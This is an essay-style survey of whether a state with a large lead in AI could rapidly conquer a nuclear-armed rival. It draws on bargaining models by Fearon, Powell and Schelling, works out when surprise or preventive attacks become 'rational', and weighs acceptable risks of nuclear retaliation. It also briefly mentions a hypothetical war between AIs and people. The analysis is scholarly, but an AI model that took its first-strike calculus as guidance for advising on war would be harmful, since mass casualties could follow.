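# Rapid conquest by a state with advanced AI, and whether striking early could be rational

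## What a rapid conquest with advanced AI would involve

A rapid conquest with advanced AI is a hypothetical war in which one state builds AI far more capable than its rivals', turns that advantage into military power, and defeats another state before anyone can respond effectively. Conquest here means taking control of the defeated state, not just destroying its army. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind, and since both have nuclear weapons, any account of such a war must also address those weapons. No such war has happened, so the literature consists of forecasts, analogies with past wars, and arguments about what a very capable machine could and could not do.

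People sometimes call the scenario an AI blitzkrieg, after the German for "lightning war". In a blitzkrieg, the attacker gains surprise, breaks through at a few points and moves so fast that the defending commanders can no longer direct their troops, so the army stops working while much of it is still intact. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the standard case. Historians dispute whether blitzkrieg was ever a formal German doctrine, and some think journalists and later writers gave the name to a run of improvisations that happened to work. An AI blitzkrieg would rely on the same mechanism. The attacker would win mainly by paralyzing the defender, and would have to finish before the defender recovered.

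### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice.

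"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a lead is that large depends on the opponents. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. No fixed level of AI capability would therefore guarantee victory to a state that reached it a week early. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

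Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, for instance by launching them from submarines the attacker failed to find. A state with this capability can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing.

Part of the premise holds as of December 2026. AI coding agents play a crucial role in building new AI systems, and a few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived, as Rendall and colleagues report. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites research by the evaluator METR which found that, up to early 2025, the length of tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. But no developer has publicly shown a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, and no state has publicly shown armed forces rebuilt around one.

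### Three reasons to attack first

In an opportunistic attack, the stronger state strikes to exploit an advantage while it lasts. A recent example is Azerbaijan's 2020 offensive in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that ethnic Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that early adoption of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the territory.

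A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Early in the Cold War, several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear arsenal. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise, and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead.

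A preemptive attack is one launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike. The standard example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still disagree about whether Egypt intended to attack.

The debate about AI often confuses these kinds of attack. Pimpale calls the American proposals "pre-emptive" and "preventive" in the same sentence, and *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell as favouring a "pre-emptive strike" on the Soviet Union, although nobody in that argument thought a Soviet attack was days away. The distinction matters because it affects which state attacks and what it needs to achieve. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* asks whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages or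 to deny them to rivals. A state that is behind and wants to deny them to a rival might only have to wreck some data centres, while a state that is ahead and wants to use its advantage for conquest has to win a war. Rapid conquest is mainly an opportunistic attack, but motives can mix, as they did when the United States had both a nuclear monopoly it could exploit and a rival about to end it.

### How the idea developed

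In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good observed that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and that this cycle might continue until machines far surpassed human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whoever went through the explosion first might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

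Readers began testing the claim against history at once. In an online reading group on the chapter, which Katja Grace (2014) hosted as *Superintelligence 7*, one participant suggested that the United States might have had such an advantage in 1945, had it been willing to bomb Soviet cities and keep going. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that the loss of a few more cities would probably have sent Stalin's army across the rest of Europe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made what seems to me the more durable point

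Christiano thought very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if the changes surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

People have long disagreed about how quickly AI could go from human level to strong superintelligence. Writers of Bostrom's generation could imagine it happening within hours or weeks. Today's systems need long training runs, and Pimpale expects the transition to take months or years, with several projects advancing at once, which makes a decisive lead less likely. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* extends the concern beyond AI to military technologies that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

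Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, then recast the idea as a contest between states in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series widely read in the technology industry and in government. By 2025, defence analysts had also taken up the idea. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, listed five national security problems that AGI would pose. The first was the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon".

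The example that Mitre (2025) gave to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so thorough that the victim cannot hit back in kind. The phrase adapts an old term for a nuclear strike that leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with. Amadori and colleagues pooled the RAND examples with Aschenbrenner's and arrived at a longer list:

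- new weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones
- defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence
- cyberattacks that disable the means of retaliation
- very large, tightly coordinated drone swarms
- automated industry that multiplies arms production
- "fog-of-war machines", which make battlefield information untrustworthy

ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes the last of these as AI systems for hiding, which might, for example, direct swarms of autonomous decoys.

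Mitre's second problem is in tension with the first. He told the senators that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a new technology matters more than being the first to achieve the breakthrough. If that holds for AGI, one state could invent a wonder weapon and another could put it to use first.

### The argument that a lead would be decisive

Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. If they worked on weapons, he says, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

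Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a technological gap on the battlefield. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least equal in numbers to the American-led coalition, and had ample time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the gap in technology at 20 to 30 years and infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough, because the leader would have superhuman systems while its rival still had roughly human-level ones. Superhuman hacking alone might shut down a military with older technology.

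Once robots automate physical labour, the leader's economy could also grow by tens of percent a year and produce interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. He fears conquest by dictatorships and does not propose that democracies attempt it. He urges democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to enforce safety rules.

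The Gulf War is good evidence that a gap in fielded equipment can decide a battle between large armies, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a state can open such a gap. The coalition had taken decades to develop and field its guided bombs, stealth aircraft and tank sights, and to train troops to use them. Its armies then needed months to assemble in the region, and its aircraft bombed for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war began. The coalition also did not try to take control of Iraq.

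### The argument that it would not

Scholars of international relations have mostly been more sceptical. Fearon argues that AGI, and even superintelligence, will not significantly increase a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent, chiefly because the opponent will still be able to destroy some of the invader's cities. Fearon complains that discussions of superintelligence resemble Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. The objection is that if one may assume any capability that physics allows, no policy could help and there is nothing left to discuss. Fearon therefore looks for limits on what superintelligence could do. For example, no machine can foresee a general's route if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be manufactured, and people who want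 different things then have to make thousands of decisions about how an army will use it.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues from game theory that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, and that even a perfect intelligence loses a good part of the time against an unpredictable opponent. AGI might have found the best available gamble for Germany in 1940, but it would still have been a gamble. Advantages also erode, as in Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming and plain netting. Even after a victory, the winner may be unable to control the country. The United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan or Iraq, but it still could not impose the government it wanted. Aschenbrenner also uses Iraq in his case that rapid conquest is possible, but he cites the battle rather than the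 occupation.

Both sceptics allow that advanced AI might give a state a temporary advantage, which is what a rapid conquest would try to exploit. Weisiger accepts that drone swarms acting at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defences, but expects the other side's countermeasures to restore the balance. Fearon grants that a state able to root out every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's command systems would gain greatly in conventional war, "at least in the short run", though he does not know whether that is realistic. Weisiger's examples come from wars in which the two sides had time to learn from each other, and Aschenbrenner's central claim is that the slower side would get no such time. How well past wars predict this one therefore depends largely on whether factories, training and testing speed up along with research. If they do, past wars are a poor guide,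 but if they keep to something like their present pace, the sceptics' examples still largely apply.

### The six steps

A successful conquest of a major power would require the attacker to do all of the following:

1. **Turn the lead in AI into forces.** The attacker needs weapons, trained units and a workable plan before its rivals reach the same AI capability.
2. **Land the opening blow.** Fast targeting, the killing of leaders and cyberattack have to stop the defender from directing its forces.
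3. **Take ground.** Troops or machines must cross defended territory, or water, and keep themselves supplied before the defender recovers.
4. **Escape nuclear retaliation.** The attacker must destroy or block the other side's nuclear weapons, or else persuade its leaders not to use them.
5. **Outrun everyone's responses.** The victim may notice the preparations, and allies and other powers may step in once the fighting starts.
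6. **Control what it has won.** A population and a state apparatus have to obey, or at least stop resisting.

The plan needs all six to succeed, which is a severe requirement. If each had a 90 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, the whole plan would work about 53 percent of the time. In practice they are not independent. An AI that can paralyse a command network may also be good at finding missile launchers, which makes the plan more likely to work than that calculation suggests. But a delay on the ground reduces the chance of success elsewhere, because it gives the defender's nuclear forces and foreign allies more time.

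A state with an overwhelming lead might also get what it wants without fighting. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while secret. A state can threaten an enemy with the first kind. But if it revealed a hidden way into the enemy's command network, the enemy would close it, so the state has to either use it or keep it secret.

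Conquest would be easier against a country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, because step four would be largely unnecessary. Even Fearon expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield may be able to seize territory from such a country.

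## When striking first is a rational choice

A state that could complete all six steps would still have to decide whether to fight, because it might get much of what it wanted by making demands. War destroys lives, equipment and wealth. In principle, two governments could avoid these losses by agreeing on roughly the division of land or influence that a war would produce. Fearon, who later wrote about AGI, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fail to make such a deal. His bargaining model gives fairly exact conditions under which a state gains by attacking early.

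### War as a failed bargain

States A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p. Fighting causes losses of c_A to A and c_B to B, measured on the same scale as the prize. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers any share larger than p − c_A to war, and B prefers any split that gives A less than p + c_B. Any split that gives A a share between those two figures leaves both sides better off than war. This range is c_A + c_B wide, so such splits exist whenever fighting causes any losses.

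Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks few leaders have enjoyed it, with Hitler as a possible exception.

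A lead in AI raises p, but that alone gives neither side a reason to fight. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while each side's costs stay at 0.15, the acceptable shares for A move from 0.35–0.65 to anything above 0.75. B should concede much more than before, but both sides still do better without a war. War is rational only if something prevents a deal, and Fearon considers three such obstacles: private information, commitments that nobody can trust, and prizes that the parties cannot divide.

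Leaders know things about their own forces that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff or keep quiet. If both players in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Similarly, before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed them if they had announced how good their forces were, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

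AI could make this worse. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's model to a period of very rapid AI progress. It describes a state that believes it has a technological advantage but cannot use it on a small scale without letting its adversaries study it and respond. Even capabilities that a government announces may be hard to judge. Goldstein makes that point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about a possible war between AIs and people, and it applies just as well to two governments trying to predict what each other's systems would do in battle.

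Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, since states can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if only one state can have the prize, the two could draw lots for it with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. Powell therefore treats an indivisible prize as a problem of trust, the same kind of problem that arises when one side can gain by attacking first.

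### When attacking first helps

Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the agreement, neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is killed cannot punish the other for cheating.

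Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share x is at least p_f − c_A. B will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − x, is at least 1 − p_s − c_B, which means that x can be no larger than p_s + c_B. A share that satisfies both exists only if p_f − c_A is no larger than p_s + c_B. Rearranged, the condition for a stable peace is:

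p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

The left side is the advantage of striking first, and the right side is the two states' combined losses from war. The table gives invented figures for three cases, assuming each state loses 0.15 from war.

| | Before AI | AI lead that depends on surprise | All-round AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance if A strikes first (p_f) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A's chance if B strikes first (p_s) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
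| Advantage of going first | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Combined cost of war | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Smallest share A will accept | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Largest share B will concede | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Stable peace possible | Yes | No | Yes |

A state with an all-round lead wins whether or not it moves first, so it can negotiate without losing its advantage. But a cyberattack that paralyses the enemy's command network may work only for the side that uses it first. In the middle column, A demands at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.50, so they go to war even though both would prefer a peaceful split.

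Fearon separates this from two other things people mean by an offensive advantage. If attacking first only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of possible deals narrows but does not vanish. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, and stalemate less likely, leaders who care mainly about survival may become less willing to fight. Advanced AI could plausibly have all of these effects, and not all of them make war more likely.

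The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no first-strike advantage can break the peace once the two sides' combined losses from war reach the value of the prize. In a nuclear war, the loss of several cities would normally far exceed that value. A disarming strike is dangerous because it would raise p_f and remove most of the attacker's losses.

Fearon himself doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to rule out every deal. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of moving first, yet they did not conclude that one of them would attack no matter what they agreed. They had already been living at peace with the same weapons. Fearon thinks such advantages mostly make war more likely by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, so that a bluff or a misjudgement does more harm. The 1914 example is less reassuring for AI, because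 leaders facing newly invented weapons would not yet have lived at peace with them.

### Reciprocal fear

A leader may also strike first because the other side might. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear could be self-reinforcing even between rational opponents.

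*The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) models the choice with payoffs to each side of 1 for peace, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for being surprised, and 0 for a simultaneous attack. Each side also faces a chance P that the other will attack without good reason, through error or madness or because it secretly prefers war. Holding fire is then worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so holding fire is better as long as P is below 1 − h.

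If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a rational leader will not strike first as long as the chance that the other side will attack for no good reason is below 50 percent. If AI makes a successful surprise attack worth 95 percent as much as peace, that limit falls to 5 percent, so even a small doubt about the other side can make striking first rational, although peace would still be better.

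Schelling also found that rational opponents who both know these figures do not grow gradually more afraid of each other. Either the chance is below the limit for both, and their fear of each other adds nothing to the danger, or it is above the limit for one of them and both attack at once. Fear does build gradually if people shoot from nervousness, because each one's nervousness increases the other's. He also reaches the rather odd conclusion that a state may gain by improving its enemy's warning system, or by visibly weakening its own ability to achieve surprise. He compares this to a business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault because neither will deal without one.

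### When power is about to shift

A preventive attack can be rational even if neither state expects the other to attack. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. The rival could promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, it will have every reason to break that promise.

Powell gives a general condition for this. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising state and the declining state could each secure by fighting, B the value of everything there is to divide now and in the future, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with the present one. War follows if:

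δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much the rising state's power grows from one round of bargaining to the next, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If the growth is larger than the saving, nothing the rising state can credibly offer will satisfy its rival.

The condition simplifies if war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the rising state's chance of winning jumps once by Δ, and both governments care about the long run. War then follows if Δ(1 − d) > d. For example, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, any jump larger than 0.25 is enough.

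Suppose two states are evenly matched today, a war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, and a new AI system will soon raise one state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. If the state without the system attacks now, it can expect half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.40. If it waits, it will have to concede what the stronger state could expect to win by fighting, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and will keep only 0.28 from then on, so it does better to attack. If the system raised the chance only to 0.6, waiting would leave the weaker state with 0.52, and it would not attack.

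The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. A state that rises slowly can compensate its rival with somewhat better terms in each period. If the shift is sudden, even handing over the entire prize for one period cannot make up for a much worse deal in all the later ones. The more a war would destroy, the larger the shift must be to make striking first rational. In this simple version of Powell's model, if war would destroy half the prize, the probability of winning would have to change by more than 1, which is impossible, so no shift in power can make such a mutually ruinous war rational.

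States also have some ways to avoid war over a shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make matching gains in territory. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes agreements to share power over AI as well as its benefits, because many governments value power for its own sake. In the model of *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state can contain its rival in limited ways while watching how it behaves. Preventive war is rational in that model only when the rival's goals are known to be incompatible with those of the declining state. A fast enough jump in AI would leave little time to watch the rival's behavior.

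Whether striking first is rational also depends on whether the rival can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment rather than ordinary economic growth. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. When they cannot, a state may try to finish before they find out. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing at all.

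AI development is only partly visible to rivals. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or designing weapons. A better training method might leave no outward sign. A rival could therefore have grounds for suspicion without being able to confirm it.

### What the leading state should do

For the leading state, whether its lead is growing or shrinking can matter more than the lead's size. Suppose state A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now and will have a 0.9 chance next year, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.2 of the value of winning. A should wait, because an attack is worth 0.4 of that value today and 0.7 in a year, and in the meantime A can make demands that its rival B has more reason to grant every month.

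A leader has least to gain from attacking early in the most dramatic versions of the scenario, such as the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes, because its lead grows every week. An early attack makes sense for the leader only if its lead is about to shrink, if the rival is about to strike, or if the rival will not concede what the leader could take by force.

When state A's lead over state B is shrinking, A is in the position of Powell's declining state. If A's chance of winning a war is 0.9 now and will fall to 0.5 when B catches up, and war destroys a fifth of the prize, attacking today is worth 0.72 of the prize. If A waits, it can expect only 0.60 in the long run, even if B gives it everything in the meantime. B could promise never to catch up, but A would have no way to enforce that promise. If war destroyed half the prize, attacking would be worth 0.45 and waiting 0.75,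 so A would do better to wait.

The leader's overall position can also improve while a particular opportunity to attack is closing. A government might be pulling ahead in AI research but have secret access to an enemy's command network that a single software update could end. It would then have good reason to use that access soon, even if it would otherwise do better to wait.

A growing lead gives the leader a reason to wait, but it gives the state that is falling behind a reason to act before the gap becomes hopeless. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives most attention to this danger. If the leader foresees it and puts the chance of an attack above Schelling's limit, it may strike first after all, starting a preemptive war even though it had no wish to use its lead.

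Staying ahead may also cost too much. President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that if the United States had to maintain an instant deterrent forever, the expense might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate cause of war. Suppose A holds half the prize but spends 0.15 in every period on deterring B, leaving it with 0.35. A war with even odds that destroyed a fifth of the prize would be worth 0.40 to A, because A could stop paying for deterrence if it won. A would therefore do better by attacking, even though neither side was gaining on the other. An expensive AI race might put a government in the same position if it saw no prospect of the race ending.

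### Whether an ultimatum would be enough

One might expect an overwhelmingly strong state to get everything it wanted by asking, and the basic model supports that. Powell shows that when both sides know all the facts, the threatened state always prefers to concede, however much it has to give up. If state A would win with probability 0.9 in a war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, it could expect 0.72 of the prize from fighting, so it will settle for that much. The threatened state, B, keeps 0.28 by conceding and can expect only 0.08 from fighting.

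But states do refuse demands, and Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. British leaders became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as they became more certain of what it was, whereas the standard model attributes war to uncertainty. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the same year, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. Fearon adds that a small nation may fight a war it expects to lose so that others will think it hard to subjugate.

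The Finns' worry that one concession would lead to further demands would be much more serious if a state with superintelligence demanded submission. A government that surrendered its weapons, or let that state's AI run its networks, could no longer enforce whatever it had been promised in return. Conceding is attractive only if the demands will then stop, and a state that will soon outmatch everyone has no obvious way to guarantee that.

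An ultimatum also gives the target a warning. Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 1, war costs each side 0.15, and A would win with probability 0.8 after a surprise attack but 0.6 against an alerted B. A surprise attack is then worth 0.65 to A. If A issues an ultimatum, the most that an alerted B will concede is 0.75, and if B refuses, A gets a war worth 0.45. The ultimatum is better for A only if B is more than two-thirds likely to accept.

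Now suppose A would win with probability 0.97 by surprise and 0.95 without it, and fighting would lose each side 0.05 of the prize's value. A surprise attack is then worth 0.92 to A, a refused ultimatum 0.90, and an accepted ultimatum 1, the whole prize. A should try the ultimatum if B has more than a one-in-five chance of accepting. So the ultimatum argument is convincing for a state whose strength does not depend on surprise, but much weaker for one that relies on a secret way into its enemy's systems.

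Extreme superiority also means that the stronger side can use violence with little loss to itself. Goldstein points out that bargaining models do not describe people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the difference in power becomes extreme. The weaker side would still have strong reasons to surrender, but the stronger side would lose little by attacking without giving it the chance.

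A ruler's interests can also differ from the country's. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose the faction keeps nine-tenths of whatever the country has if it stays in power and one-tenth if it loses office. Its chance of staying in power is 50 percent in peacetime and 90 percent after winning a war. The country has an 80 percent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth about 52 percent of the original prize to the faction. The enemy's complete surrender without a fight would be worth only 50 percent, so no concession could persuade the faction to choose peace. A dictator who expected victory to secure his rule might therefore choose a war that made no sense for his country.

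### The break-even chance of retaliation

An attacker facing a nuclear-armed victim has to weigh the gain from conquest against the chance of losing its own cities. Let G be the value of conquest minus the value of the best outcome available without war. Let L be the attacker's loss from nuclear retaliation and q the probability of retaliation. The attacker can expect to gain only if q × L is smaller than G, so q must be below G/L.

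G is often much smaller than the prize, because a state strong enough to attempt conquest could probably get a good deal by making demands. The table shows the largest chance of retaliation that a rational attacker could accept, assuming the rest of the plan is certain to work.

| Cost of retaliation compared with the value of conquest | No peaceful gains available | Demands would yield 90 percent of the value |
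|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 1% |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Which row applies depends on what a leader cares about. A leader who valued conquest at $20 trillion and each citizen's life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, would count 20 million deaths as a loss of $200 trillion and belong in the first row. If 200 million died, the same leader would belong in the second row, even without counting the destruction of the economy. A dictator who cared little for the population but expected to die in the war might still reach similar figures.

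The rest of the plan could also fail. If each of the other five steps had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the acceptable risk of retaliation would fall by about two-fifths, even if failure left the attacker no worse off.

The victim can deter an attack without convincing anyone that it would certainly retaliate. Schelling argued that a threat that leaves something to chance can be enough, such as a 5 percent risk that a crisis will get out of hand and end in all-out war. If retaliation would do the attacker 100 times as much harm as conquest is worth, that risk amounts to an expected loss of five times the gain. An attacker would need to be confident that the victim's damaged nuclear forces would not fire, whether on orders or by mistake.

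Fear of the other side's attack raises the limit. If a leader believes that not striking leaves a chance w of an equally damaging nuclear war, and that striking now would remove that chance, then striking is the better choice whenever q is below G/L + w. With a limit of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of war later, the leader could accept a 6 percent risk of retaliation. This makes frightened leaders more dangerous here than greedy ones, because a leader who overestimates w can decide to strike when the prize alone would never justify it.

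### What attackers have expected

These calculations describe what a leader ought to weigh. In *Conventional Deterrence* (1983), the political scientist John Mearsheimer studied what leaders actually weighed before deciding whether to start conventional wars. He examined Allied and German decisions in 1939 and 1940 and the wars between Israel and Egypt, then used these cases to assess the prospects for deterrence between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He found that deterrence tends to fail when an attacker expects a quick, decisive victory with few losses.

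*Origins of the War In Ukraine* (acTVism, 2026) restates the theory, which starts from three strategies open to an attacker: a blitzkrieg, a war of attrition, and a limited-aims strategy. The first two aim at a decisive victory, which a war of attrition seeks by wearing the enemy down. A limited-aims strategy means seizing a piece of territory and then going on the defensive. Deterrence is likely to fail if leaders believe that a blitzkrieg will work, but it will usually hold if they expect a war of attrition.

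Germany's attack on France shows how a new plan can win over opponents of an attack. In the autumn of 1939 Hitler wanted to attack in the west, but many of his generals objected because the existing plan seemed likely to lead to another long war. Much of their resistance faded after the army adopted the plan to break through the Ardennes, although the balance of forces had changed far less than the plan. An AI system that produced a persuasive plan for a fast victory could weaken deterrence in the same way, even if it had not yet improved any weapons.

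On this view, the defender has to make a quick win look impossible. Gerson, a defence analyst who has studied American conventional deterrence, considers it central to stop an opponent from winning before substantial US forces can arrive.

Mearsheimer's cases come from conventional wars, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a state able to destroy the attacker's cities. It is also hard to distinguish leaders who attacked because they expected a quick victory from those who had already decided on war and then talked themselves into expecting one. Mearsheimer accepts that military doubts do not always prevail. In an interview with SSQ, the US Air Force's strategy journal, he said that the political forces pushing a state towards war are sometimes especially powerful. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 to take a strip of land east of the Suez Canal and force a new round of diplomacy,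 without expecting to destroy the Israeli army.

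## Turning a lead in AI into military power before rivals catch up

The conversion time is how long a state needs to turn a lead in AI into weapons, trained units and a workable plan. The lead is the time a rival needs to reach the AI capability that the leading state has now. A rapid conquest is possible only if the lead is longer than the conversion time. If a state is nine months ahead and needs three years to build the force its AI has designed, its rival will match that AI more than two years before the force is ready.

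This test is a little too strict, because the rival has to convert its AI too. If both need three years, the leader's new weapons still arrive nine months before the rival's. But the rival may not need matching weapons to spoil the attack. It would have equally good AI long before the leader's weapons were ready, and could use it to close the holes in its networks, plan its defence and work out what the leader is building. It may also convert faster, because it can copy what the leader had to invent or because it has more factories.

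### From a model to a fighting force

Turning a lead in AI into military power involves research, design, testing, production, training and deployment. These steps can overlap, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

The evidence of acceleration is strongest in research. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, roughly twice as fast as the trend up to early 2025. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the earlier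 data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Unlike most of METR's tasks, weapons research can't be checked by running a program. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Choosing what kind of force to build is similarly hard to check, because only a war would fully test the choice.

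Design can be very quick even without AI. For the Mustang fighter, most of the time between the order and full use in combat came after the design work. An American company finished the first airframe in 1940, less than four months after receiving the order, but the aircraft did not enter combat until 1942, and the version that could escort bombers deep into Germany reached squadrons only in late 1943.

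Testing takes time because engines, explosives and radio links have to work despite heat, salt water and jamming. A superintelligence could simulate much of this and run many physical trials at once. But it could learn how an enemy's secret equipment behaves only through spying or combat.

The best figures on production come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money and demand, a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant can take only 6 to 10 months. They assume throughout that ordinary engineers and managers run the work.

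Autonomous weapons change training more than any other step. An army can train one software pilot and copy it into a million drones. The officers who command the drones and the crews who repair and move them still have to learn a new way of fighting, unless machines replace them too. Deployment then means moving everything within reach of the enemy, preferably undetected.

Some uses of AI don't require most of these steps. A cyberattack needs no factory, and an army can load better targeting software onto the missiles and drones it already owns. The state might then turn its lead into military power in weeks or months, but it would fight with roughly the hardware it had before.

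### The case for fast conversion

AI is already speeding up the research that produces AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect at Anthropic, a leading American developer. The reported speed-up is about twofold, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that this rules out the strongest sceptical view, that extra research labour would achieve little without more computers for experiments. He still thinks a shortage of computing could slow progress later, and considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. If AI sped up weapons research in the same way, Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of military progress in under a decade would seem less fanciful.

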